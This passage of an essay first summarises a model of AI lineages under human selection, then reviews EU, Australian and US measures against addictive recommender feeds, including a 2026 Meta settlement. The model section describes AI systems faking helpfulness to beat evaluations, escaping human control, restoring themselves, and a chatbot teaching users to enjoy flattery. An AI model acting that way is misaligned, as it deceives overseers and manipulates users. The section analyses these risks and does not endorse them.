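The arrangement can break down on either side. An AI lineage can put resources into restoring itself, and once that protects it more than helping humans does, selection abruptly switches from favoring helpfulness to favoring self-restoration. Or the number of copies may grow until a fixed amount of human help, divided among them, is too little to make helping worthwhile. On the human side, somebody has to check which systems are helpful, which takes effort but benefits everyone. In the model, people who check have fewer descendants than people who don't, unless they keep enough of the benefit for themselves. Even then, checking survives only if enough people already do it, because a few people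 who direct their help accurately can't make helping worthwhile for the AI when many others give theirs carelessly.

Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited human trait that spreads or dies out over generations of 25 to 30 years. This is hard to take literally because their AI generations last between three months and a year. The reasoning applies more naturally to institutions. For example, a newspaper that pays for careful audits of chatbots also benefits readers of every other newspaper, and it may close its audit desk in a bad year.

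Even where selection favours some helping, the AI may help too little for people to thrive. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from one starting point, varying only the timing of the shocks. In 52 per cent of them, the AI became helpful enough within ten human generations to secure human population growth. The danger is smaller if the AI can't restore itself at all. A shrinking human population then restores fewer copies of the AI, so the AI declines too, and under the model's assumptions it can't drive humanity to extinction.

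Penalties help only within limits. In another version of the model, people restrict the copying of systems they judge unhelpful, but they misjudge 10 per cent of cases. Helping reduces a system's copies by 10 per cent, faking helpfulness by 15 per cent, and escaping human control by 20 per cent. Real helpfulness wins only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a system's copies. A lighter penalty isn't worth avoiding. Under a heavier one, helpful systems lose so many copies through misjudgement that faking becomes the better strategy. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, also reports simulations in which both too little and too much governance lead to bad outcomes, though that model represents governance very abstractly.

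Lo and Zhao assume that copies in a lineage act independently, that unhelpful AI harms human population growth, and, in most of their results, that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours. They describe their thresholds as "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts", because nobody knows the real values of *p*, *c* or *s*.

The AI in the model can fool an evaluation, but it also can't change what people count as help, and that missing effect matters most for a self-reinforcing proxy optimum. A chatbot that taught its users to enjoy flattery would lower *s*, because they would then rescue a chatbot that flatters them. Adding this effect would make helpfulness harder to sustain than the table suggests.

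### Europe's rules for feeds

Governments and courts have begun to give platforms a motive they may otherwise lack. The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. They must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data. Every year they must also assess whether their services create systemic risks, including risks to children and to mental health, and pay for an independent audit. They must reduce any risks they find. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

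The law led to one quick correction. In April 2024 TikTok introduced an app in France and Spain that let people earn points for watching videos and exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission opened proceedings that month. TikTok suspended the scheme within days and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU. The scheme was new and easy to understand, and TikTok could drop it without changing its main product.

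TikTok's main app has been harder to deal with. The European Commission opened an investigation into its design in February 2024. Two years later, in February 2026, it reached the preliminary view that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations made the app addictive, in breach of the Digital Services Act. A system that retrains weekly would have retrained about a hundred times in that period.

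The right to a feed without profiling has also needed enforcement. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice easier to find on Facebook and Instagram and to stop the apps from switching users back to the personalised feed. Even a well-designed option helps only people who already want to leave, so it won't help the chess player who is happy with his obsession. The experiments on Meta's platforms and X suggest that the political attitudes of people who do use such an option may hardly change.

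### Age limits

Australia has gone further for children. Since 10 December 2025, it has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. By mid-January 2026, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the country's online safety regulator.

That number shows that the companies acted, but it is itself a proxy. Some children had several accounts, some will have opened new ones with a false age, and on some services anyone can watch without logging in. The number also doesn't measure whether Australian teenagers now sleep better or feel less anxious, so the regulator has commissioned a study that follows families over several years to find out. An age limit takes children out of the loop but doesn't change the recommender, which goes on learning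 from everyone else.

### Lawsuits over addictive design

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so lawyers have sued over the design of the platforms instead. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) describes the first such case to reach a verdict, in Los Angeles in March 2026. A 20-year-old woman said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in the harm, awarded her 3 million dollars and recommended another 3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused to order a new trial in June, and Meta and YouTube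 appealed in July.

The jury needed only to find that the design was negligent and had harmed her. It didn't have to decide whether the feeds had changed her tastes to make her more predictable, an effect researchers have not shown for any real platform. A repair can work without the right theory of the harm, as London's sewers did, but only if it happens to remove the real cause.

State governments have had more effect. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of a California law that forbids personalised "addictive" feeds for minors unless a parent agrees, but it did block a rule about hiding like counts. Meta later accepted a similar rule as part of a much larger settlement.

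In 2023, twenty-nine states sued Meta, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Four of them went to trial on 18 August 2026, and eight days later Meta settled with nearly every state without admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The California Attorney General's office lists the main terms in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Unless a parent lifts the restrictions, users under 18 will have two hours a day on the platforms and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. They won't see like counts, and they can choose a feed that isn't personalised.

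Meta will pay up to about 17 billion dollars over ten years. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, compare this with the company's 2025 revenue of 201 billion dollars. At that level, the total is about a month's revenue, or less than 1 per cent of revenue a year over the ten years. The limits on teenagers' time may matter more to Meta than the money.

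About 5 billion dollars of the total depends on Meta's rivals (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable terms, Meta will pay the extra money, cut the daily limit to one hour and extend the night block to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. This condition addresses the problem that the reservation companies had in San Francisco. A platform that restricts teenagers by itself may send them to a competitor, so Meta has a reason to want the same rules for everyone. If its rivals refuse, the stricter limits may never take effect.

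The settlement also creates a way to gather evidence of harm that doesn't depend on Meta's engagement figures. An independent auditor will have access to the company's staff, raw data and internal documents, and can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it. Bansal and Hendrix report that the auditor's other recommendations won't be binding and that the states will apparently have to keep its reports confidential, so parents and outside researchers may never see the data. CyberInsider reports that a new research foundation will receive data from users who agree to share it. Those users may not be typical, since teenagers who hide how much time they spend online are unlikely to volunteer.

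Some of the settlement's terms could become new proxies. Meta must respond within six hours to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content, and it could meet that target with fast replies that leave the content in place. The two-hour daily limit is harder to meet without real change. It also restricts what the recommender can gain, because no choice of video will keep a teenager watching once her time is up. Within the two hours, though, the software can still learn from whatever holds her attention, and her feed remains personalised unless she changes it. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford quoted by Bansal and Hendrix, points out that the settlement doesn't cover infinite scroll.

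Claims by individuals and school districts continue. Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial began on 28 October. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction* reports that the two plaintiffs sued in 2023 over features including endless scrolling. Meta settled on 30 October, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Such settlements compensate people and make harmful design more expensive, but they also end a case before a jury has weighed the evidence about what the design did.
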